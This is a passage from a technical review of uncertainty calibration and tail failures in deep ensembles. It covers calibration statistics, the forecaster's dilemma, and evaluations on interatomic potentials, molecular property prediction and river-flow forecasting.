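$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same confidence. The irreducible loss comes from randomness that no model could predict. If the 100 mistakes are unpredictable, the whole Brier score of 0.0099 is irreducible, but if they are all on night photographs, the whole score is grouping loss, and a better model could remove it.

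To estimate the grouping loss, Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide inputs with similar confidence into regions and compare the accuracy in each. This gives only a lower bound, since the true probabilities can also vary within a region. They found grouping loss in existing image and language networks, particularly under distribution shift. No method can guarantee correct probabilities for every individual input, so in practice someone has to choose the groups. (The coverage guarantee of standard conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from held-out errors, is also an average over inputs.)

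Recalibration can improve average calibration while leaving some groups of predictions poorly calibrated. In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, Pernot (2022) examined a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the Diffusion dataset. Recalibration moved the variance of its z-scores from 0.5 to 0.96, close to the target of 1, but caused large deviations among the predictions with the smallest uncertainties, which are the ones a user would trust most.

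### Equal scores with different tails

Averages can hide severe errors in regression too. The table compares two invented models that each make 10,000 predictions, always with a stated standard deviation of 1. Model A's errors follow a Gaussian with that standard deviation. Model B makes ten errors of 20, and its other errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.775.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
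|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NLL | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Mean squared z-score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 96.5% |
| Number of z-scores beyond 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Largest z-score | about 4 | 20 |

Model B's ordinary predictions are too cautious by just enough to offset its ten severe errors, so the first three measures are equal. Its coverage differs, but that difference suggests only that its intervals are too wide. Only the count of large z-scores and the largest z-score reveal the severe errors.

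A better scoring rule would not solve this in general. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and they extend it to combinations of scores. The true distribution still has the best expected score, but a forecast that is wrong only beyond an extreme threshold can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best. For example, if one outcome in a million exceeds the threshold and the forecast gives those outcomes a hundredth of their true density, the expected NLL rises by less than 0.000005.

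### Two tests of average calibration that disagree

Even average calibration is hard to test when a few errors or uncertainties are very large. Let $E_i$ be the error of prediction $i$ and $u_i$ its stated standard deviation. One common test compares the mean squared error with the mean variance, for example through the relative calibration error:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\sqrt{\langle u^2 \rangle} - \sqrt{\langle E^2 \rangle}}{\sqrt{\langle u^2 \rangle}}$$

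The angle brackets denote an average over the test set, and the target is 0. The other test uses the mean squared z-score,

$$\text{ZMS} = \left\langle \frac{E^2}{u^2} \right\rangle,$$

whose target is 1. Both tests assume that each error is a random draw from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $u_i$, so they should lead to the same conclusion.

Two statistics for testing average calibration, the relative calibration error (RCE) and the mean squared z-score (ZMS), often disagree. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both to nine published sets of predictions of chemical and material properties, made with several kinds of model and already recalibrated. A set passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for the statistic included its target value. The tests disagreed on five of the nine sets. Three passed on RCE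 and failed on ZMS, and two did the reverse, though narrowly. On 33 later sets, all from random forests, the tests agreed only 14 times.

The cause is heavy tails, which means extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian. Suppose 99 predictions have a stated standard deviation of 1 and errors of 2, and one has a stated standard deviation of 20 and an error of 1. The mean variance is 4.99 and the mean squared error is 3.97, so by RCE the model's uncertainties are slightly too large on average. But ZMS is 3.96, which correctly reflects that the typical uncertainty is half as large as it should be. The huge uncertainty dominates the mean variance but adds only one small z-score to ZMS.

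Pernot checked this explanation by removing up to 10% of the predictions, starting with those that had the largest uncertainties. ZMS stayed within its original confidence interval on all nine sets, while RCE left its interval on three. He also simulated datasets that were calibrated by construction, so about 95% of them should have passed each test. With Gaussian z-scores, about 95% passed the ZMS test however heavy the tail of the uncertainties was, while the pass rate for RCE fell below 80%. With heavy-tailed z-scores, both tests became unreliable, and their pass rates fell as low as about 65%. Pernot concludes that ZMS is more reliable than RCE but not fully reliable.

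The confidence intervals are part of the difficulty. Pernot used the bootstrap, which recalculates a statistic on many random resamples of the same data. If the data happen to contain none of the rare, very large errors, the resamples contain none either and the interval is too narrow, but a few such errors can make it extremely wide. In one of the later sets, on the elastic properties of materials, five outlying errors among 5,905 predictions raised ZMS to about 820. If those five account for nearly all of it, their z-scores are around 1,000. The set still passed the test because its interval was wide enough to include 1.

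Pernot's most promising alternative is to replace standard deviations with prediction intervals or full distributions. Coverage is a more stable statistic, but the five errors above would count as ordinary misses.

### Ranking errors and estimating their size

Some users only need to know which predictions to check first, so the order of the uncertainties matters more to them than their size. In *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) tested this order for networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. Gustafsson and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to distance estimates. The test gradually removes pixels, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error of those that remain as a sparsification curve. Removing pixels in the best possible order gives an "oracle" curve. The area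 between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE).

AUSE is zero whenever the uncertainties rank the errors perfectly, however large or small the uncertainties are. If five errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and their stated standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, the ranking is perfect but every z-score is 10. Multiplying all the uncertainties by the same number changes the z-scores but not the sparsification curve. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022) points out that two methods can have the same sparsification plot even if one understates its uncertainty and the other overstates it.

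Ilg and colleagues compared ensembles of eight predictions with and without a learned variance. Unlike in standard deep ensembles, each network in their bootstrapped ensembles trained on a different 67% of the data.

| Method | AUSE, spread only | AUSE, with learned variance |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.133 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.212 | 0.158 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.191 | 0.134 |
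| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.209 | 0.127 |

A single network with a learned variance ranked its errors better than any of the spread-only ensembles, and adding seven more such networks helped only a little. These results favour using the learned variance to decide which pixels to distrust, but they don't show whether the stated uncertainties were large enough.

Pernot objects to using the oracle to judge stated standard deviations. Even a perfectly calibrated model can't match it, because a prediction with a large uncertainty will often have a small error by luck. He proposes simulating errors from the stated uncertainties many times and plotting the average curve as a reference. If the model's actual curve, plotted as root mean squared error, lies above this reference, its errors are larger than its stated uncertainties imply. The end of the curve matters most for tail failures because it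 contains the predictions with the smallest uncertainties, but few cases remain there, and the reference is least precise. Pernot repeated his advice against the oracle in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), but AUSE remains a standard measure in optical flow, and *U²Flow* (2026) uses it.

### How many test cases a low failure rate requires

A test set without a single severe error may simply be too small. If failures occur independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

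$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 test cases without a failure. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the "rule of three". If none of $n$ patients has a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$ (*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*). Smaller tests can easily miss a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with this rate has a 73% chance of getting through 313 cases without a failure.

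*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser-based object detection, describes this number as necessary but not sufficient, because any failure raises it. One failure raises it to about 4,700 cases. The cases must also be independent, and successive frames from one recording usually are not.

The bound applies to the average failure rate on data like the test data. If night photographs make up 1% of a test of 3,000 cases, there are only 30 of them, and 30 correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% on night photographs. Bounding that rate below 1 in 1,000 takes correct answers on about 3,000 night photographs, which means drawing about 300,000 photographs at random. The test gives no bound for kinds of input that do not occur in the test data.

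### The forecaster's dilemma

If we look for rare, severe failures by testing a model only on extreme outcomes, such as the largest floods, even a perfect forecast will look too confident. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and the variance of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

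| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | NLL, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes | NLL, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 1.22 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 1.42 | 4.30 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 5.90 | 1.61 | 1.88 |

The extremist does best on the top 5% of outcomes. These outcomes are high partly because their noise was high, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, for example, the perfect forecast averages 0.67. The perfect forecaster always states a variance of 0.67, so its mean squared z-score is 1 over all cases but about 3.2 in the top 5%. The effect is weaker when the noise is small. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that this kind of evaluation gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the probability of extreme events.

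Selecting cases by error size is even more misleading. If a model's errors follow its stated Gaussian exactly, the worst 1% still have z-scores beyond 2.6. A collection of severe misses is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence unless we also know how many predictions they came from.

The fairer test groups cases by what was known beforehand, such as the inputs or the forecast itself. In any such group, the perfect forecaster's mean squared z-score should be close to 1, and the extremist's constant error of 2.5 is obvious. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) groups river flows both by forecast and by outcome. But grouping by forecast puts extreme outcomes that the model failed to predict among its ordinary forecasts, where many unremarkable cases can hide them.

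Allen and colleagues offer a way to examine extreme outcomes without this bias, by checking their occurrence and their severity separately. For occurrence, they compare how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ with how often the forecasts implied they would:

$$\frac{P(Y > t)}{\mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)]}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome $Y$ is at most $t$, and the ratio should approach 1 as the threshold $t$ rises. If the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$ add up to 12 over a test set and 60 outcomes exceed it, the ratio is 5. The severity check compares each outcome above $t$ with the part of its forecast distribution above $t$. This check also selects cases by outcome, but it is fair because it conditions the forecast on the same event. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of extreme events overall and still badly underestimate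 their size.

### What a claim about the tail should report

A claim that a deep ensemble has tail failures, or has none, should include:

- **Counts of severe errors.** These are the numbers of z-scores beyond limits fixed in advance, such as 3 and 5, beside the numbers expected under the stated distribution, together with the largest z-score. For a classifier, the equivalent is the number of mistakes made with a confidence above 0.99, beside the number that those confidences imply.
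- **The size of the test.** The number of independent cases gives an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is especially important if there were no failures.
- **Results by group.** The same counts and limits should cover groups defined by inputs or forecasts before anyone looked at the outcomes.
- **Size as well as ranking.** An AUSE needs a mean squared z-score beside it, or another measure that changes when all the uncertainties are too small.
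- **Occurrence and severity.** If the claim concerns extreme outcomes, it should compare both with the forecasts and state the threshold.

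## Tests against reference calculations in chemistry and materials

Chemistry and materials science offer an unusually clean test of deep ensembles because researchers can calculate a reference answer for almost any input. The networks predict the energy of a group of atoms, or the forces on them, and a quantum-mechanical calculation supplies the reference value. Repeating the calculation gives the same value, so random noise in the outcome can't explain a large error. Researchers can also pick structures that differ from the training data and check whether the ensemble's uncertainty grows along with its error.

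The reference values come from approximate theories, so an error in these tests is a disagreement with a calculation that may itself be inaccurate. Most of the studies use density functional theory (DFT), which is practical for a few hundred atoms. Coupled-cluster calculations are more accurate but take far more computing time, so they are available for fewer structures.

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the types and positions of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each atom. Neural-network potentials learn this function from quantum-mechanical calculations and run much faster, so researchers use them to simulate more atoms over longer times. A long simulation can reach structures unlike any training example, such as a crystal with a newly formed defect, and users want a warning from the ensemble when that happens.

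Spread-only ensembles don't estimate noise, but this is not a disadvantage here because the reference data have none. Tolloso and colleagues explain that the members of a full deep ensemble still learn a variance from noise-free data, because the variance also reflects their other errors on the training structures.

### Errors many times larger than the spread

The two oldest tests, from 2022 and 2023, used spread-only ensembles and trained each potential on a single substance. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained eight networks for each of four systems: a pair of atoms, an aluminium surface, liquid water and a benzene molecule. For the last three, they compared the error in each force with the spread and looked for a constant $c$ such that

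$$\text{error} < c \times \text{spread}.$$

The table gives the smallest $c$ that works for every prediction and the smallest that works for 90% of them.

| System | Training structures | Test structures | $c$ for all predictions | $c$ for 90% of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | Simulated at 300 to 1,000 K | Simulated at up to 1,500 K | 62 | 14 |
| Liquid water | The 300 with the lowest energy | Higher energies | None | 7.7 |
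| Benzene | The 250 with the lowest energy | Higher energies | 8.2 | 1.4 |

If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the spread, 90% of them would be below 1.64 times the spread. The benzene ensemble was therefore slightly underconfident on most predictions. The water and aluminium ensembles were overconfident in general, by factors of about 5 and 9. A user who knew these factors could correct for this by multiplying each ensemble's spreads by its factor.

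Tail failures would remain after such a correction. The constant needed for all predictions is 4.4 times the constant needed for 90% of them on aluminium, and 5.9 times on benzene. These ratios are no evidence of tail failures beyond those that come from using so few networks. If the true force and the eight predictions were all random draws from the same Gaussian, a test with 30,000 to 100,000 forces would typically give a ratio of five or six. With Gaussian errors and a well-measured spread, the ratio would be only about 2.6, but eight networks measure the spread only roughly, and when they happen to agree closely, even an ordinary error is many times the spread. On water, the networks agreed exactly on some forces that were wrong, so no constant is large enough. Those errors need not have been large, because any error exceeds a spread of zero.

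Kahle and Zipoli used the DeePMD architecture for aluminium and water and NequIP for benzene, so their study can't show whether the material or the architecture made the difference.

Their simplest system, a pair of atoms, shows how members come to share an error. A known formula gave the energy at any distance, and the networks were trained on the energies at ten distances. All eight networks in an ensemble departed from the formula in much the same way below 0.35 and above 0.45 nanometres, where there were no training data. The direction of the error depended on the activation function, which determines how a hidden unit responds to its input. At long distances, networks with the S-shaped tanh function predicted energies that were too low, and those with ReLU units predicted energies that were too high. The members of each ensemble had the same activation function, so they erred in the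 same direction.

Kahle and Zipoli also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample 100 networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior. These networks disagreed strongly outside the training range. The ten data points were therefore compatible with many different predictions there, but eight ordinary training runs produced networks with predictions similar to one another. The sampling used a very broad prior for the parameters, which probably explains some of the extra disagreement.

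### Silicon crystals predicted from liquid silicon

NequIP did well on benzene, but Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) found it overconfident in a harder test, described in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*. They trained 30 networks on DFT simulations of liquid silicon at 2,000 K and five densities. Atoms in a liquid take many different arrangements, so the researchers expected the training data to cover many of the arrangements found in solids. They then tested the ensemble on liquid silicon at other temperatures, eight crystal phases, two kinds of defect and a surface.

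On liquid silicon, the errors and the spread were both small, but most of the structures with the smallest spreads had errors larger than their spread. On the crystals, almost all the errors exceeded the spread, and some were about five times as large. The ensemble also ranked the wrong crystal as the most stable. Its error in the energy needed to form a defect was around 1 electronvolt (eV) for both a missing atom and an extra atom, and its surface energy was 0.5 eV too low. All three of these predictions were more than one spread away from the reference value.

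Even a calibrated model's errors would exceed one standard deviation about a third of the time, so the errors for the defects and the surface are weak evidence of overconfidence by themselves. But the errors were that large for almost every crystal structure, which is strong evidence of general overconfidence. An error of five standard deviations is a tail failure by the Gaussian standard, but the crystal tests contain few independent cases, because the points for each phase are the same crystal at slightly different volumes.

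The spread was too small because the networks' errors were strongly correlated. On 1,000 liquid structures, the correlation between any two networks' errors was about 0.85. If the networks' errors are similar in size, about 85% of the average squared error is common to all of them and only 15% shows as disagreement. The ensemble's typical error is then about 2.4 times the spread, even on the liquid it was trained on. The correlation was about 0.88 for networks trained on other samples of liquid structures, so giving each member a different sample of the same kind of data would not have helped.

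Lu and colleagues also found that the spread kept growing until they used about 30 networks, when it was 2 to 2.5 times its value with four. For independent training runs, the formula for the expected spread gives a standard deviation only about 14% larger. The difference may be because a few of the 30 networks predicted very different energies from the rest, and a group of four usually included none of them.

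### Spread that stops growing outside the training data

Multiplying the spread by a constant factor would not correct its underestimates of the error in the silicon results. As Lu and colleagues followed a crystal through a range of volumes or a defect through its relaxation (the movement of the atoms to a lower energy), the error and the spread often changed independently. Along one path, the spread more than doubled or halved while the error stayed near 1 eV. Along a few others, the error rose while the spread fell. Two crystal phases had similar spreads, although the predictions were quite accurate for one and qualitatively wrong for the other.

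In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined this problem more systematically on carbon. They built ensembles of 100 point predictors in four ways: from separate random initialisations, as in a deep ensemble; from bootstrap samples of the data, as in bagging; by dropout; and from snapshots of a single training run. They estimated uncertainty only from the spread of the predictions.

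The training data were DFT calculations for diamond, graphite and one or two layers of graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms. On held-out structures of the same kind, most methods gave a spread similar in size to the error. The bootstrap ensemble's spread was too small, especially for forces, although it correlated best with the errors. Snapshots from one training run gave nearly the same results as 100 separate runs with random initialisation.

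The researchers then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the natural spacing of the atoms, and the DFT values fell within one standard deviation. The predictions worsened under strong compression or stretching, often without a matching increase in the spread. For diamond, most DFT values fell outside one standard deviation, whatever the spacing. Diamond's energy should rise as it is stretched, but the predicted energy levelled off.

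The diamond result is surprising because the training data included 759 diamond structures. These came from simulations of moving atoms, and Kurniawan and colleagues found that their local atomic arrangements hardly overlapped with those in the stretched and compressed crystals. Training data can therefore include many structures of a material without covering the form that a user needs.

In all four kinds of ensemble, the spread first grew outside the training data, though more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. For graphene and graphite, this appeared only when the researchers changed the spacing by up to 20%. This pattern is worse than general overconfidence because a warning threshold could catch structures just outside the training data but miss those much further out, where the errors are largest.

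One suspected cause was the tanh function, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Far from the training data, many hidden units in every network might reach these limits, so the predictions would barely respond to further changes in the input. The units were near their limits in strongly compressed graphene, but also at the natural spacing, where the predictions were accurate. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore concluded that this can't be the whole explanation. A graph network called SchNet was also overconfident outside the training data, and the spread of its predictions levelled off in some cases. The study shows errors and spreads along a few curves for each material, so it shows where tail failures can arise but not how often a real simulation would reach them.

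### A learned variance on new molecules and at higher energies

The members of a full deep ensemble also predict a variance, which provides a second way to detect such errors. Tolloso and colleagues tested this in 2026 with ensembles of ten networks based on the MACE architecture. Their data came from a collection of 3,114 molecular formulas, each with many arrangements of the atoms. They trained some ensembles only on 5,000 coupled-cluster energies. They pretrained the others on 50,000 DFT energies and then fine-tuned them on the coupled-cluster energies.

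The researchers created two kinds of distribution shift. In one, they held out 40% of the formulas. In the other, they trained on the lower-energy half of each formula's structures and tested on the highest-energy 45%, which are generally more distorted. They repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions by stated variance into 15 equal groups and calculated the expected normalised calibration error:

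$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{|\text{MV}_b - \text{MSE}_b|}{\text{MV}_b},$$

where $\text{MV}_b$ is the mean stated variance in group $b$ and $\text{MSE}_b$ is the mean squared error. A group whose variance is too large adds less than 1 to the sum, so an ENCE above 1 requires overconfidence in at least some groups. The table gives the ENCE of the full stated variance, including the spread. "Recalibrated" refers to a correction fitted on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

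| Test structures | Coupled-cluster only | Recalibrated | Pretrained | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar formulas | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| New formulas | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Lower energies, as in training | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Higher energies | 1.64 | 6.42 | 2.97 | 8.11 |

The ensembles were not generally overconfident on new chemical formulas, but they were at higher energies. If all 15 groups were equally affected, an ENCE of 2.97 would mean that squared errors were about four times the stated variance, so typical errors were about twice the stated standard deviation. The pretrained ensemble's root mean squared error rose from about 8 meV per atom at the lower energies (1 meV is a thousandth of an eV) to about 59 at the higher ones, and its stated uncertainty did not grow enough to match. Ensembles trained and tested only on DFT energies were also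 overconfident at higher energies, despite having ten times as many training structures, so more data of the same kind did not fix the problem.

The learned variance still helped considerably. When the spread alone was used as the stated variance, the same pretrained networks had an ENCE of 13.3 at higher energies. By the same conversion, typical errors were then nearly four times the stated standard deviation, compared with twice when the learned variance was included. These networks were trained with a variance output, so a separately trained spread-only ensemble would give a slightly different result.

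The correction in the table is isotonic regression, which maps each predicted variance to the typical squared error of predictions with that variance. The map can create ties but never reverses the order of the variances. It worked well on familiar data but made the overconfidence at higher energies much worse. The map is flat beyond the largest variance in the held-out data. If that variance is 4, a new structure with a predicted variance of 25 gets the same corrected value as one with a variance of 4. The correction therefore removes the increase in uncertainty that would have served as a warning.

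Longer training also made the learned variances worse. The results above are for networks saved at their lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data, which the pretrained networks reached after one to three passes through the coupled-cluster data. When training continued to 100 passes, the learned variances shrank along with the training errors, while the errors on new structures hardly changed. The ENCE of the learned variance alone reached about 80 on new formulas and 200 at higher energies. The spread was more stable, so the total uncertainty deteriorated less. By the $2V$ identity, the remaining overconfidence must come from the variance outputs. Stopping early largely avoided this problem for new formulas, but not for higher energies.

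### The worst structures

The ENCE is an average over groups of more than 300 structures, so these results show general overconfidence but not the number of tail failures. They also leave out the structures most likely to be tail failures. Tolloso and colleagues excluded 13 to 16 of the 5,000 higher-energy structures in each split, or about 1 in 350, because each had two atoms closer together than any pair in the training data. The predictions for these structures were so poor that a single one could dominate the average error of a test set. They would be tail failures only if their stated uncertainty was also small, which is unknown because the structures were excluded.

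The exclusion rule uses only the positions of the atoms, so anyone running a simulation could apply it before trusting a prediction. It also takes far less computation than an ensemble. In a later experiment, however, the pretrained ensemble failed catastrophically on one structure that the rule had not excluded, and the researchers removed that structure by hand.

Among the familiar formulas, however, an ensemble ranked a structure with a very large error as the most uncertain of all 5,000. This single structure, in one split, widened the confidence interval for the average error of the ensembles trained only on coupled-cluster data. The ensemble's uncertainty for it may still have been too small, but someone who checked only the most uncertain prediction would have found the error.

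### Evidence in favour of ensembles

Other methods of estimating uncertainty in this field also tend to be overconfident, and they have not clearly done better than ensembles. In a 2023 comparison described by Tolloso and colleagues, Tan and colleagues tested ensembles of network potentials against three methods that need only one network, including a single network with a learned variance. No method was best on every dataset and measure, and ensembles remained strong at generalising to new structures. Lu and colleagues cite this comparison as one of several in which ensembles were slightly more reliable than the alternatives and every method tended to understate its uncertainty. They add that the unfamiliar structures in those comparisons were much closer to the training data than silicon crystals are to liquid silicon.

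In a 2023 study cited by Kurniawan and colleagues, Carrete and colleagues compared several ways of building ensembles for simulations outside the training data. The more elaborate uncertainty estimates did not consistently identify difficult structures better than simple committees, as the field calls spread-only ensembles.

Researchers often use uncertainty mainly to identify difficult structures, so that they can decide which reference calculations to run next. In active learning, they calculate the energies of the most uncertain structures and add them to the training data. This only requires the uncertainties to rank structures well by error, and in the MACE experiments the ranking improved at higher energies even as calibration worsened. For the pretrained ensemble, the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error was 0.46 at the lower energies and 0.64 at the higher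 ones. The higher-energy errors varied more in size, which made them easier to rank.

To test whether uncertainty helps in choosing training data, Tolloso and colleagues took 2,500 higher-energy structures, added the 500 most uncertain to the training data and continued training. On a separate set of higher-energy structures, this reduced the pretrained ensemble's error by 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom more than adding 500 at random did. For the ensemble trained only on coupled-cluster data, the advantage over random selection was 0.8 to 1.6 meV per atom. Selecting structures by the spread alone worked as well as selecting by total uncertainty for the pretrained networks, and slightly better for the others.

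Kahle and Zipoli had found less benefit from selecting forces by spread. On aluminium, forces with a high spread had only marginally larger errors than forces chosen at random. The difference was clearer for water and benzene, but many of the high-spread forces on benzene were accurate, so selecting by spread would have led to many unnecessary reference calculations. The usefulness of the ranking therefore varies between systems as much as calibration does, and an ensemble can be well calibrated on average without being good at ranking.

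Recalibration is also worthwhile for simulations that stay close to the training data. Busk and colleagues (2023) combined full deep ensembles of graph-network potentials with a correction fitted after training, to bring the predicted uncertainty closer to the observed error. The same type of correction also worked in domain for MACE, where it cut the pretrained ensemble's ENCE from 0.43 to 0.15 at lower energies. The corrected uncertainties are risky to use in a simulation that leaves that domain.

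### Properties of whole molecules

Neural networks also predict properties of whole molecules, such as solubility, but most of the data for this task come from laboratories. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* compares methods on 16 datasets, of which only three contain quantum-mechanical reference values. The rest include measurements of solubility, toxicity and binding to proteins. On such data, an ensemble that estimates uncertainty only from the spread of its networks' predictions may give intervals that are too narrow because they leave out measurement noise. Narrow intervals here are therefore weaker evidence of shared errors than the silicon results.

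Single-network methods were also overconfident. The 90% intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained between 9% and 72% of the true values, depending on the dataset, and less than 54% on most datasets. Evidential regression, in which one network predicts a distribution over the mean and variance, did better on 13 of the 16 datasets, but its intervals still contained only 41% to 53% of the true values on several. On some datasets, its epistemic uncertainty was lowest for molecules unlike the training data. These coverage figures show general overconfidence but don't measure how often tail failures occur.

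Results on the quantum-mechanical datasets suggest another source of shared error, the way molecules are represented. The networks in this comparison receive a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, which omits much of its electronic structure. On two of the three datasets, correcting the predictions with data from similar molecules brought little or no improvement, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the graph. A network given only the graph must predict the same value for every shape a molecule can take, even if the reference values differ. All members of an ensemble built on that graph share this limitation, so their agreement gives no information about the resulting error.

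## Tests on river flow, weather and engineering simulations

All members of an ensemble receive the same inputs, so an error in those inputs affects every prediction. In the molecular tests, the inputs left out part of the electronic structure. River forecasts similarly rely on imperfect rainfall data, and the measured flows used to check them also contain errors. Engineering simulations are more like the quantum-mechanical tests, because repeating a simulation gives the same answer.

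### Floods above the training record

Gallant and Wilson tested ten networks that predict the daily flow of rivers in western Canada. The networks are LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps. Each prediction uses a year of daily rain, snow and temperature data, plus fixed features of the catchment (the area that drains into the river), such as its slope and glacier cover. The data cover 269 catchments with unregulated rivers. Training used data from 1980 to 2005, and testing used about 878,000 cases from 2013 to 2022, each covering one day in one catchment.

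The basic network was accurate by the standards of the field. In the median catchment its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's long-term average flow. The ten networks differ only in their random seeds and predict no variance, so they form a spread-only ensemble.

To compare the errors with the spread, Gallant and Wilson calculate an under-dispersion factor for a group of test cases:

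$$\text{UDF} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the errors in the group}}{\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\,\sqrt{\text{average of } s^2}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

The factor is 1 if the true flow behaves like an eleventh network. The true flow would then have variance $s^2$, the mean of the ten networks would have variance $s^2/10$, and their difference would have variance $1.1\,s^2$. The numerator measures scatter around the group's mean error, so it excludes any error that is the same in every case in the group. The factor would exceed 1 here even without shared model errors, because the spread leaves out noise. Gallant and Wilson therefore pay more attention to how the factor changes with flow than to its size.

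They sorted the days in each catchment into ten groups, once by observed flow and once by predicted flow. The table shows five of the groups. Errors are observed minus predicted flow, in millimetres of water per day over the whole catchment.

| Group | Factor, by observed flow | Mean error | Factor, by predicted flow | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 2.00 | −0.10 | 2.10 | −0.01 |
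| Fifth | 2.23 | −0.16 | 3.26 | −0.03 |
| Seventh | 2.20 | −0.17 | 4.00 | −0.01 |
| Ninth | 2.27 | −0.08 | 4.37 | +0.07 |
| Highest tenth | 5.76 | +1.30 | 4.27 | +0.25 |

Both groupings contain the same errors, distributed differently. If a storm raises a river far above an ordinary prediction, that day falls in the highest group by observed flow but somewhere in the middle by predicted flow. Sorting by observed flow therefore collects most of the missed floods in one group and makes the other groups look better. This effect, called the forecaster's dilemma, also explains the mean error of 1.30. Sorting by predicted flow avoids it, so the rise from 2.1 to 4.3 is the better evidence that overconfidence grows with flow.

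The largest factor comes from observed flows. It was 10.4 for flows above the 99th percentile of a catchment's training record, 14.4 above the 99.9th, and 17.9 on the 603 catchment-days above the highest flow in the record. Flows above the 99.9th percentile were also 2.3 times as common in the test period as in the training period.

Selecting cases by outcome may explain less of the 17.9 than one might expect, because the factor ignores the group's mean error. In the Gaussian simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's errors on the top 5% of outcomes vary less than the forecasts imply once the mean error is removed. But the networks probably underestimate floods by different amounts in different catchments, and subtracting one mean from the whole group does not remove those differences. The 603 cases are not independent, since a flood can last several days and one storm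 can hit neighbouring rivers. A few very large errors may account for much of the standard deviation.

The measurements are also least certain for these floods, because gauging stations convert water level to flow using a curve fitted to past measurements, and a record flood lies beyond the end of that curve. Gallant and Wilson cite typical error bounds of 10% to 20% for high flows and argue that such errors can't by themselves explain why the factor grows so fast. This is plausible, though the errors may be larger for the largest floods.

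Errors in the weather data could matter as much. The rain and temperature figures come from a reconstruction of past weather on a grid, averaged over each catchment. If the reconstruction misses half the rain in a storm, all ten networks will predict too little water, and they may well agree closely with each other.

The spread was much better at ranking errors. When Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of cases with the largest spread, the root mean squared error of the rest fell to 29% of its original value. Removing the 10% with the largest actual errors would have reduced it to 14%, and removing cases at random would have left it unchanged. However, removing the highest predicted flows reduced it to 35%. Within the top tenth of observed flows, ranking by spread reduced the error to 61%, ranking by actual error to 21%, and ranking by predicted flow to 67%. Most of the spread's ranking ability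 therefore reflects the larger errors at high flows, which can be identified without an ensemble.

Multiplying the spread by a constant would not make it the right size, because when the spread doubled from one group of predicted flows to another, the errors became about 2.5 times as large. The factor also varied widely across the 269 catchments, from 1.03 to 10.8, and tended to be slightly larger where the spread ranked errors better.

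### Forest biomass and a learned variance

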